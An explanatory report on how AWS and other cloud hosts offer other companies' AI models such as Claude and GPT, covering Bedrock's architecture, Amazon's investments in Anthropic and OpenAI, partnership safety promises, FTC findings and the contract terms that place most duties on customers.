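# Can a cloud host enforce responsible use of another company's AI models?

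## Who does what when a cloud company hosts another company's AI model?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power over the internet, and all three also sell access to AI models that other companies trained. A bank that wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, can buy access from Anthropic directly or through its existing cloud account. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), an article on the prospectus Anthropic filed that October before its stock market listing.

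Someone who misuses a model through a cloud company does so using that company's account system and often its machines. Some of the work of preventing harm may therefore fall to the cloud company, although it did not build the model. How much it can do depends on which of several arrangements it uses to offer the model.

Four parties are involved. The developer is the company that trained and owns the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The host is the cloud company whose infrastructure and account system customers use to reach the model. The main host in this report is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The customer is the business or agency that uses the hosted model, often inside its own product, and the end users are the people who use that product. Amazon gives the example of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which built Claude into its customer-care assistant through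 AWS. A passenger who writes to that assistant is an end user and doesn't need an account with AWS or Anthropic.

A model consists of weights, the large set of numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. Inference means running the model on input text, called the prompt, to produce a text response, called the output. Developers of closed models keep the weights off customers' computers, so customers send prompts to a server and get outputs back. Whoever operates that server can record, filter or refuse the traffic.

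A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are built into the weights. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the model then carries that training. Other safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless and can block the harmful ones, but it works only if the server's operator turns it on. Hosts and developers also publish acceptable use policies, which list the uses they forbid.

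### The routes from developer to customer

The oldest arrangement is rental. AWS supplies chips and data centres, and the developer trains and runs its models on them. Project Rainier, a cluster that AWS built with Anthropic, has nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic put its total use in April 2026 at more than one million of these chips, to train and serve Claude. Anthropic is a customer of AWS in this arrangement. Under what AWS calls its shared responsibility model, AWS protects the infrastructure and the customer keeps control of the content it puts there, which for a developer would include the weights and the training data. Amazon did not explain in its announcement what its staff can observe of the work on those chips. It must know how much capacity Anthropic uses in order to bill for it, but it can't tell from that figure whether a training run is dangerous.

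The host has a much larger role when it runs a managed model service, which lets customers call many companies' models through one interface. Amazon's is Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI and Microsoft's is Foundry. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude was the only frontier model on all three clouds. On Bedrock, AWS runs its own copy of each model and answers the requests itself. Bedrock's catalogue is wide and grows quickly. Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 among the additions in its third-quarter results.

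Customers can also use Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) announced as generally available on 11 May 2026. Anthropic operates this service separately from Bedrock. AWS supplies the login, access controls and invoice, and its guide describes the product as "a commercial integration for billing and access". An AWS gateway checks the customer's credentials on each request, obtains a signed token that identifies the caller, and forwards the request with the token to Anthropic, whose systems run the model. To sign up, customers must create an Anthropic organisation and accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. They also request higher rate limits from Anthropic.

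At launch, Anthropic processed this traffic outside AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that the company now uses AWS infrastructure for every workspace (the unit into which a customer divides its usage) created since 18 September 2026. Anthropic still operates the service, so it could run Claude in an Amazon building without AWS having any say over the model's answers. The location of the machines is therefore a poor guide to who controls the model.

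AWS (2026) offered Claude Fable 5 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS on the day it came out, 9 June 2026. Customers can run work on both services and switch if one fails. They could easily avoid a safety rule that applied to only one service by using the other.

Open-weight models differ because the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. AWS added DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to Bedrock in March 2025 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models that August, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Customers can also import their own copies of Qwen models into Bedrock and, since November 2025, of gpt-oss models. In February 2026 AWS extended its fine-tuning service for open-weight models, which lets customers train them further for their own goals. Such training can weaken the refusals the developer built in. If AWS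 delisted an open-weight model (removed it from its catalogue), a determined customer could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

A host may also buy shares in the developer. The shares give it a financial interest and perhaps some influence, but they don't give it access to the model's weights or users' prompts.

### How Bedrock runs a model

Much of Bedrock's design depends on the account that holds the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS sets up one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every AWS region (a geographic group of data centres). The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and developers cannot access any of them, including the one that holds their own model.

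The developer delivers its model to AWS, which then puts what it calls a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in the deployment account. AWS mentions only software here, but the weights must be in the account too, because the software could not answer a request without them.

A customer sends a request, signed with AWS credentials, to a Bedrock address. AWS checks that the account has permission to use the model and is within its quota. The copy of the model in the deployment account processes the prompt, and AWS returns the output to the customer. AWS may run automated abuse detection on the traffic. It then adds the usage to the customer's bill. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes part in any of these steps.

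Developers cannot enter the deployment accounts, so they cannot read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. AWS presents this as data protection, and it is a good reason for a hospital or a ministry to choose Bedrock. The lack of access also prevents developers from monitoring their own models for misuse, and it probably slows fixes. Anthropic can change Claude immediately on the servers it operates, but new features on Bedrock follow AWS's release schedule, and a corrected model or filter would presumably have to go through AWS too.

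The barrier has had one notable exception. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS has since dropped that arrangement and now keeps and reviews the material itself.

The table shows who controls what on each route. The first row applies AWS's shared responsibility model to a developer that rents servers. The two middle rows are based on AWS's and Anthropic's own descriptions of their services. The last row follows from how Bedrock works and from the weights being public.

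| Route | Weights | Filters and other safeguards | Logs of prompts and outputs | Customer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for its own customers |
| Closed models on Bedrock | Developer owns them; AWS holds and runs the copy | Developer trains in refusals; AWS runs abuse detection | AWS, for models that require retention; developer has no access | AWS |
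| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS handles billing and identity data | AWS handles login, access and billing; Anthropic sets rate limits and usage terms |
| Open-weight models on Bedrock | Public; AWS runs a copy | AWS, plus any refusals still in the weights | AWS, if it retains them | AWS |

The entry on logs for Claude Platform on AWS leaves out a small disagreement between the two companies' documents. In its June 2026 guide, AWS called both companies "independent data processors". According to Anthropic's later documentation, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs, and AWS processes only billing and identity data. CloudTrail, AWS's audit tool, can also record a customer's requests, so AWS may be able to tell which account called Claude and when, but not what it asked for.

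### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers. It had invested $8 billion in the company before April 2026. That month it announced another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later, "tied to certain commercial milestones". Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. GeekWire noted that a large nuclear power plant produces about 1 gigawatt.

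Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026, with $15 billion still available under the $20 billion facility, according to EconoTimes' reading of Amazon's quarterly report. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports at least $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion more. Both total $33 billion, and the breakdowns agree if the first $5 billion from the facility is counted as money still to come. The spending commitment is now at least $110 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036. Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion at the end of June, more than ten times what Amazon had paid, according to Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026).

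That stake gives Amazon little formal power. The preferred stock it bought in 2026 carries no votes. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that, under the share structure in the prospectus, strategic partners largely hold a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon therefore cannot vote out Anthropic's management if it finds the company's safety work inadequate.

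Amazon's deal with OpenAI involves larger sums. On 27 February 2026, the two companies announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met (OpenAI, 2026). They expanded an existing $38 billion cloud agreement by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. They also agreed to build a service on Bedrock in which OpenAI's models keep context and memory between tasks. The remaining $35 billion lapses if the cloud partnership ends, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, which relies on GeekWire's analysis of the deal documents.

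Amazon's rivals have similar ties. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and up to $5 billion into Anthropic, by GeekWire's count, and Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend about $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. All three cloud companies sell computing power to Anthropic, compete with it and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

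It is hard to say whether Amazon or Anthropic depends more on the other. Anthropic needs Amazon's chips and earns much of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, which should give a host some leverage. But if Amazon stopped offering Claude, it would lose sales and might reduce the value of its own shares, while Anthropic would still have Google, Microsoft and its own direct business.

### Policing customers and policing developers

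The question of whether a host can enforce responsible use is really two questions, and the evidence for one says little about the other.

One question is whether the host can police its customers. If a Bedrock customer uses Claude to write malicious software, AWS can cut off the account, because it runs the server and knows which account is responsible. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may use automated detection to look for violations of its own terms or the developer's. It may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply. AWS can therefore enforce Anthropic's rules as well as its own. It sees individual end users less clearly, because a customer such as Lyft may pass on requests from thousands of them under one account. AWS makes the customer responsible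 for what those users put in.

The other question is whether the host can police the developer. Suppose Anthropic states that its classifiers block requests for help with cyberattacks, but they do not. Suspending individual customers would not fix the classifiers. AWS would have to discover the fault, by testing the model or examining evidence Anthropic chose to share, and then press Anthropic to fix it or stop selling the model. On Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of the model that it can test at will. When it only rents out servers or handles billing, it has no such copy, and it can learn about the safeguards only from the developer or by using the product as any customer could.

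The developer can also set conditions. AWS's staff may review what customers write to the Fable models because the developer requires human review as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

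## What do the partnership agreements promise about safety?

AWS can cut off a customer that misuses a model, and it can test the copies of other companies' models that it runs. Any promise to do either would most likely appear in Amazon's deals with the developers or in its own published pledges and policies.

Somebody can enforce a safety promise in a partnership agreement if the text specifies who is bound by it, to whom they owe it, exactly what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they fail. Otherwise, others have to rely on the company's goodwill or its fear of embarrassment.

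### The announcements with Anthropic

The most specific safety promise about Bedrock dates from 25 September 2023, when Amazon first agreed to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023) devotes one sentence to the host's commitment. Anthropic wrote that, as part of the agreement, Amazon "is committed to promoting and implementing safety best practices on Amazon Bedrock". The stated aim was the responsible use of "our products and services".

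The promise binds Amazon, and the reference to the agreement suggests that Amazon owes it to Anthropic under a contract. If the contract has a matching clause, Anthropic could in principle sue over it. But the companies released no contract with the announcement, so readers can't check whether it has one. The duty is also vague. AWS could claim to be implementing best practices whether it published a guide for customers or blocked every request for malicious software. Anthropic named no standard, deadline or inspector for Bedrock.

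The promise also covers only how customers use Claude. Amazon did not undertake to examine the model itself. Anthropic kept that responsibility, promising to test new models before deployment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It also said its governance would stay the same, with its independent trust continuing to guide the company. Amazon received a minority stake but no stated role in the testing.

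Amazon left the Bedrock sentence out of its own announcement, published the same day, so that promise comes in Anthropic's words rather than Amazon's. Amazon described the partners' "expertise in safer generative artificial intelligence" and listed the standards bodies and industry groups both belonged to. It used firmer language about supply, saying Anthropic would train future models on Amazon's chips, run most of its work on AWS and make "a long-term commitment" to offer later models through Bedrock. Amazon ended with a disclaimer that actual results could differ from its forward-looking statements, including those about the "reliability, safety, security, applications, or effectiveness" of AI technologies. Listed companies routinely attach such disclaimers to limit claims from investors, and this one would not cancel a duty in a contract.

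When Amazon announced a further investment in Anthropic in November 2024, the safety language was reduced to praise from Matt Garman, the head of AWS, for Anthropic's "commitment to responsible development of generative AI". Amazon also promised to improve the performance, security and privacy of Claude on Bedrock, but security and privacy here protect the customer, not people whom the customer might harm.

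A smaller change in the same announcement concerns fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals. In 2023 Anthropic had said that customers would be able to fine-tune Claude on Bedrock "while limiting the potential for harmful outcomes". A year later Amazon dropped that qualification and presented fine-tuning as a benefit that only AWS customers would have for a time with each new Claude model. AWS may well have kept whatever controls it had without mentioning them.

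By April 2026 the agreements between Amazon and Anthropic covered gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon attributed the relationship to "a shared commitment to rapid innovation, responsible AI development, and delivering results for customers". It then listed what the relationship already included: joint work on chips, the Project Rainier cluster, services for customers, and AWS's position as Anthropic's main training and cloud provider. None of these is a safety measure. Amazon reported that engineers from the two companies were in contact about chips almost every day, but it described no similar contact between their safety teams.

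Anthropic's own announcement that month contains no safety promise. It gives figures that either company could check against an invoice or a power meter: total spending, total capacity, and the nearly 1 gigawatt that should be running by the end of 2026.

### The announcement with OpenAI

Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI follows the same pattern, with even less about responsibility. OpenAI specified how much Trainium capacity it would use, which chip generations the deal covered and which of its products AWS would distribute. It made no commitment with Amazon on responsible AI. The closest it came was describing Frontier, its product for managing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with some independence), as having "built-in governance, and enterprise-grade security".

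Governance here means a customer's supervision of its own software. OpenAI's companion post, *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), uses the word in the same sense and also offers businesses "the right controls" for long-running work. Such tools may stop an agent from deleting a company's records by mistake. They wouldn't do much about a customer who wants the agent to break into someone else's network, because that customer would operate the controls.

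Companies write announcements to attract customers and investors, so they may leave out safety promises that are in the contracts.

### What an enforceable promise looks like

Amazon has published part of a partnership agreement by filing its *Equity Commitment* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Under this letter agreement, Amazon must buy the second and larger block of its OpenAI shares.

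The letter requires an Amazon subsidiary to pay OpenAI $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, and Amazon guarantees the payment. Before each purchase, OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer must sign a certificate that OpenAI has met its obligations. If either side defaults, the other can claim damages or ask a Delaware court to order it to perform. Except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct, the letter caps monetary payments at the amount still outstanding.

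The letter might also address safety in the parts that Amazon blacked out, which include the definitions of "Material Breach" and "Specified Event", the milestone that obliges Amazon to pay, and two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements". OpenAI must make its best reasonable efforts to notify Amazon of a Specified Event within two business days of OpenAI's senior managers learning of it. A dangerous failure in a model could conceivably count as one, but so could a lawsuit or a regulator's decision. The letter also provides for a Specified Event to end, which suggests a condition that can pass rather than a single accident.

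GeekWire reported speculation that the hidden milestone was artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as telling CNBC that the company no longer signs deals that stop when it reaches that point. His answer doesn't reveal the redacted terms. Amazon says it withheld them because the information "is not material" and because it treats such information as private.

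Even if one of the hidden terms concerned safety, outsiders couldn't enforce it, because the letter states that only the parties and their successors may enforce its terms. A hospital that relied on OpenAI's models through Bedrock, or a company attacked with their help, would have no rights under the letter.

Rules about running a model would more naturally belong in the joint collaboration agreement between AWS and OpenAI, which covers the services that AWS will offer with OpenAI's models, than in a share purchase agreement. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice to the SEC that accompanied the letter, mentions the collaboration agreement and a separate contract for cloud services, but Amazon attached neither. It also left out an investment letter and a pricing addendum that the share agreement refers to. Amazon and Anthropic did not release a contract with any of their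 three announcements. All of these publications therefore lack the terms most likely to settle who must filter, monitor or withdraw a model.

### What FTC staff found in the private contracts

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents and contract terms as well as public statements. The companies supplied information until September 2024, so the report does not cover the 2026 deals.

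Staff found that investors could influence developers in ways that differed between partnerships. At least one agreement let the host's executives consult with or advise the developer. Another term gave a host advance notice of important decisions. One partnership gave the host input on a subject redacted in the published version. Staff noted that the hosts had used such rights to varying degrees and that their effect on a developer's daily work could also vary.

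The hosts had broader access to information. Several partnerships gave them access to some of the developer's core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or sell it. Staff also described direct access to model specifications, development methods, and how developers test and deploy models. At least one partnership let employees work inside the partner company, and one company called these embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

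In the companies' documents, hosts wanted this access for commercial purposes, although it could also teach them a good deal about a developer's safeguards. One host planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Others wanted to learn how to build frontier models (the most capable ones), or to predict how many data centres the industry would need. One host looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership's contract explicitly required the companies to exchange financial and performance information. Staff reported no comparable requirement to share safety test results.

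Commercial terms on release timing could also affect safety. One partnership effectively required the developer to keep its models on the host's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly. Under such a term, the developer couldn't release a new model on its own service before launching it on the host's. This helps the host compete, but it also puts pressure on any review of the model. A host that wants to offer a new model on the first day can test it beforehand only if the developer provides a copy early. If the host finds a fault, it may delay the developer's launch as well as its own.

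Staff mention safety once in their account of the key terms, and not as a contractual right. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a company spokesperson said that regular meetings with stakeholders would continue, partly to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

This is weak evidence that the contracts lack safety terms. The staff were studying competition, so they had little reason to describe a clause about weapons research or malicious code, and they removed or anonymised details to protect trade secrets. The report does show that cloud companies could negotiate detailed rights to information when they wanted them, so a right to see safety evidence would have been an ordinary term for these contracts.

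### Voluntary pledges and Amazon's own framework

Outside its partnerships, Amazon joined Anthropic and other companies at the White House in July 2023 to support what Amazon called "voluntary commitments" to foster the safe, secure and responsible development of AI. Anthropic stressed that the two had joined independently. Neither company therefore promised to supervise the other, and Amazon did not mention hosting when it described the pledges.

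The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around the May 2024 summit in Seoul, are more demanding. Each company had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The central commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risks below those thresholds (AWSInsider, 2024). Amazon endorsed the commitments, and its general counsel, David Zapolsky, linked them to an effort to establish global norms.

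A host's obligations depend on what "deploy" means. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, so in ordinary language it deploys Claude. On that reading, Amazon would have to keep a dangerous Claude model off Bedrock even if Anthropic were willing to release it. On a narrower reading, each company is responsible only for the models it built, and Anthropic's own thresholds apply to Claude.

The signatories had until a summit in France in February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and Amazon's follows the narrower reading. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe dangers that may emerge "as we develop" more capable models, where "we" means Amazon. It sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations, and for the automation of AI research. Amazon tests a model before deployment, and if it reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards or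 hold it back.

Amazon confirmed this focus in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international scheme under which AI companies describe how they manage risk. The submission applies the framework to Nova, the family of models that Amazon builds itself. The Bedrock catalogue offers both Nova and Claude, but the scope wording commits Amazon to this testing for Nova and does not extend the commitment to Claude or OpenAI's models.

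This division has some merit, because Anthropic knows far more about how it trained Claude than AWS does, and a second full round of tests would be slow and expensive. Anthropic also has its own policy for dangerous capabilities. But a developer under commercial pressure would be judging its own product, with no promise from the host to check it again. The problem is harder with open-weight models, since a host may offer one whose developer has made no comparable pledge.

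Microsoft and Google have safety policies similar to Amazon's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies, including Amazon's framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The common elements METR identified include capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. They don't show whether Microsoft applies its thresholds to models that other companies supply through Foundry.

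The table applies the five questions to Amazon's main promises up to this point, with its purchase of OpenAI shares for contrast.

| Promise | Whom it binds | To whom | To do what | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on Bedrock, September 2023 | Amazon | Probably Anthropic | Promote and implement unspecified "best practices" | Nobody named | Depends on an unpublished contract |
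| "Responsible AI development", April 2026 | Amazon and Anthropic, loosely | Nobody named | Nothing specific | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Each company that joined | The public, informally | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Nobody named in the partners' announcements | Voluntary, so mainly criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company that joined | The public, informally | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that safeguards can't keep below them | Each company, against thresholds it sets | Voluntary, so mainly criticism |
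| Amazon's safety framework | Amazon | Nobody outside Amazon | Test its own frontier models; add safeguards or hold them back | Amazon | No contractual remedy |
| Purchase of OpenAI shares, 2026 | Amazon and its subsidiary | OpenAI | Buy about $35 billion of shares | OpenAI's executives certify its side; a court settles disputes | Court order or capped damages |

### AWS's responsibility to "the Internet and society as a whole"

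AWS went further on 30 June 2026, the day before Claude Fable 5 returned to Bedrock after a suspension. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that when AWS releases models it considers its responsibilities to customers and also to "the Internet and society as a whole".

Herzog described AWS as releasing models, in a post about a model that Anthropic had built. The verb matters because Amazon's framework had tied its duties to developing models, whereas Herzog accepted that offering someone else's model carries its own responsibility. She also extended that responsibility to people who have no contract with AWS, such as the owner of a server that a Bedrock customer might attack.

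In the post, Herzog wrote that the new safeguards' most important objective was to keep adversaries from using such models for deep vulnerability research, the search for security flaws in software. She wanted defenders to get the same abilities early enough to protect their systems first, but acknowledged that customers want new models as soon as possible after release. AWS therefore presented its task as balancing these aims, and it did not specify a level of risk at which it would refuse to offer a model.

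AWS reported that its AI Red Team, whose members try to make models misbehave, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. Herzog wrote that AWS believed the resulting model further reduced the risk of misuse without giving adversaries significant new capabilities. This shows that a host can help test and change a developer's safeguards. However, this is AWS's own account, and the post includes no test results that would let readers judge its conclusion.

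The statement is still a weak promise, binding AWS only in that the company made it publicly. AWS considers its responsibilities to society, but Herzog did not promise to red-team the next Claude model, or models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, before adding them to Bedrock. The post names no outside body to review AWS's decisions and no consequence if AWS gets one wrong.

The commitments on response times came from the developer, Anthropic. It had published a scheme for rating the severity of reported problems, along with service-level commitments, which are promises to respond to a given standard. Herzog welcomed this as a "first structure" that the industry could refine, but she set no deadline for AWS to act on a report about a model it hosts.

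## What do the hosting terms require, and of whom?

AWS's published standard contracts for Bedrock place nearly all duties on the customer. They are much more exact than Amazon's public promises, which leave most duties vague. A large customer may negotiate different terms.

### How the documents fit together

A business that calls Claude on Bedrock accepts several documents. The base document is the Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated on 1 June. It takes effect when the customer clicks to accept it or first uses any AWS service, whichever is earlier.

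The Customer Agreement incorporates the Acceptable Use Policy, which applies to everything AWS sells, from data storage to email. It also incorporates the Service Terms, which set rules for individual products, including Bedrock. If the documents conflict, the Service Terms override the Customer Agreement, which overrides the Acceptable Use Policy.

AWS also has a Responsible AI Policy, which expressly covers "third-party models" (AWS, 2025), so it applies to a customer's use of Claude as well as Amazon's own Nova. The Customer Agreement doesn't name this policy, but the Service Terms make customers responsible for complying with it (AWS, 2026). A customer that breaks the policy therefore also breaks its contract with AWS.

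The customer makes a second contract with the developer. Under the Service Terms, anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock agrees to that company's terms. AWS collects these terms in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which includes Anthropic's terms of 18 August 2025. Anthropic's terms are between Anthropic and the customer, and AWS is not a party. They incorporate Anthropic's Usage Policy and its rules on which countries it supports.

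| Document | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Agreement | Customer and AWS | The customer answers for its account and its end users, and covers AWS's losses from claims about their use. AWS takes reasonable security measures and limits its own access to customer content. |
| Acceptable Use Policy | Customer | Avoid six kinds of forbidden use and help AWS remedy any violation. |
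| Responsible AI Policy | Customer | Avoid seven further kinds of use; assess and supervise consequential decisions. |
| Service Terms | Mainly the customer | Follow the rules for each product and accept the developer's terms. AWS defends customers against some copyright and similar claims over its own models. |
| Anthropic's terms for Bedrock | Customer and Anthropic | The customer follows the Usage Policy. Anthropic defends the customer against some copyright and similar claims. |

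AWS can change its own terms by posting a new version, and a customer accepts the change by continuing to use the service. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded several changes to the clause on abuse detection. The Service Terms of 11 May 2026 mentioned only automated detection. By 1 June, they allowed AWS to store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. On 9 June, AWS limited storage to certain models, allowed itself to review suspected violations, and added the consent clause behind Fable 5's data transfers to Anthropic. AWS had removed the consent clause by the 1 September version, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

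### Forbidden uses and consequential decisions

The Acceptable Use Policy is short and general. AWS (2021) forbids customers from using its services to engage in illegal or fraudulent activity, violate the rights of others, encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm, promote child sexual exploitation, break the security of any computer or network, or send spam. The policy does not mention AI, and AWS last updated it two years before Amazon first invested in Anthropic.

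The Responsible AI Policy adds seven prohibitions for AI services:

- deliberate disinformation or deception
- violating people's privacy, including by unlawful tracking
- imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent or another right to do so
- harming or abusing a minor
- harassing people or encouraging others to harm them
- deliberately getting round safety filters, or prompting a model to break AWS's policies
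- letting a weapon perform a lethal function without human authorisation or control

Under AWS's ban on bypassing filters, a deliberate jailbreak is a breach even if the answer harms nobody. The ban has no exception for researchers testing a model's safeguards. Some developers' licences go further. Luma AI, another developer on Bedrock, forbids its customers to publish benchmarks or run security tests on its models, and Cohere, which develops language models, bans benchmarking and competitive analysis. These licences don't bind AWS, but they could deter customers from gathering independent evidence about a model's safety.

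Neither AWS policy mentions biological or chemical weapons, although Amazon's own safety framework sets thresholds for both. The policies' bans on illegal activity and serious harm would cover an attempt to build such a weapon. They give much less guidance on a biology student's questions about a dangerous virus, so AWS would have to rely on its own judgement or on the developer's rules.

The policy allows customers to use AI for what AWS calls consequential decisions, which affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety. But customers must evaluate the risks and put suitable human oversight, testing and other safeguards in place. Examples of these decisions include medical diagnosis, court proceedings, hiring and dismissal, lending, housing and government benefits.

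A bank that uses Claude to help decide on loans would therefore have to assess the risk of unfair refusals and have staff supervise the decisions. It wouldn't need AWS's approval, and AWS sets no standard for the assessment. The bank must provide information about its intended uses and its compliance if AWS asks, but a poor assessment could go unnoticed until then.

The Service Terms also state that AWS's AI services are not intended for hazardous environments or critical systems where a failure could cause death, serious injury or damage. Nor are the services meant to make clinical decisions by themselves. A hospital could use a model on Bedrock to support a doctor's diagnosis, but the hospital would be responsible for any liability. Anthropic's terms likewise leave the customer to decide when a person should check Claude's output, and require the customer to warn users that factual statements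 may be false.

### Whose content is it?

AWS classes every outside model on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", which the Customer Agreement excludes from the definition of AWS's services. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, but that wording doesn't cover a model that AWS doesn't count as a service. AWS also disclaims any warranty that Third-Party Content will be free of errors or harmful components, so customers can't treat a model's presence on Bedrock as AWS's guarantee that it is safe.

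AWS separately promises to defend a customer, and pay any judgment or settlement, if somebody claims that the output of a listed generative AI service infringes their intellectual property. The list includes Nova, Titan and various Amazon applications, but does not name Claude or any other outside model. Anthropic makes a similar promise for Claude.

AWS withdraws its protection if the customer interferes with the available filters or fails to turn them on. This gives customers of Amazon's own models a financial reason to keep safeguards running. Anthropic's protection doesn't have this filter condition, but it covers only use that complies with Anthropic's terms.

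AWS treats Claude on Bedrock as third-party content, but it counts whatever a model produces for a customer as that customer's content. If Claude writes a malicious program for a customer, the program is therefore the customer's content, and the customer has promised that its content will not violate the Acceptable Use Policy. The customer must also ensure that its end users comply with AWS's policies.

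There is a reasonable case for putting this responsibility on the customer. The customer chooses what product to build, knows more about its users than AWS does, and can require them to log in or verify who they are. If someone asks for code that exploits a security flaw, the customer may be able to tell whether the request comes from a company's own security team. But the customer can't examine the model's weights or retrain it to refuse. Anthropic could, and AWS runs the copy of the model that the customer uses, yet the standard terms put most of the financial risk on the customer.

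### AWS's right to ask questions and suspend access

AWS may ask customers about their intended uses and, to check compliance, request information about their content, including copies of the application that end users run. Its Acceptable Use Policy also lets AWS consider a customer's ability and willingness to comply, including the customer's procedures for preventing and removing forbidden content. A customer with good controls may therefore be treated more leniently after a violation than one with none.

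AWS may suspend a customer or a single end user immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk to its services or any third party, could expose someone to liability, or is a material breach. It could therefore suspend a customer whose hacking tool endangers a hospital, even if its own systems are not at risk. AWS normally gives customers two business days to remove prohibited content that they store or generate, but it can act without warning if the content is illegal or threatens its services.

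A suspended customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension. AWS can end the contract if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. It can also end any customer's contract on at least 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

AWS can choose whether to use these rights. In its published terms, it doesn't promise customers or the public that it will investigate a report, find a jailbreak or suspend a dangerous account, and its Bedrock guide uses the same permissive wording. The Responsible AI Policy describes AWS as committed to developing safe, fair and accurate AI services and to giving customers tools and guidance, but it doesn't commit AWS to checking models that other companies developed.

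A customer would also struggle to enforce Amazon's earlier public statements, because the Customer Agreement replaces all previous written or spoken representations on its subject. Anthropic's 2023 sentence about safety best practices on Bedrock is therefore unlikely to give an ordinary customer a contractual right.

### What developers' licences add

Anthropic, Cohere, Luma AI and AI21 Labs each sell their own models on Bedrock under their own terms, although the customer gets one bill from AWS. The differences between those terms matter most when a customer breaks the rules or a model causes a loss.

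| Developer | When it may have access suspended | Usual limit on what it owes the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When it reasonably believes that the customer or a user has broken its rules, or that its services face a risk or attack | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months |
| Cohere | If the customer doesn't fix a suspected material breach within 14 days of notice; sooner if there is a risk of irreparable harm or a risk to other customers | Six months' fees or $500, whichever is greater |
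| Luma AI | Immediately, if the customer breaks its restrictions or acceptable use rules | Six months' fees or $50, whichever is greater |

These limits do not apply to Anthropic's and Cohere's promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims. AWS similarly limits most of its liability to 12 months' fees for the service concerned.

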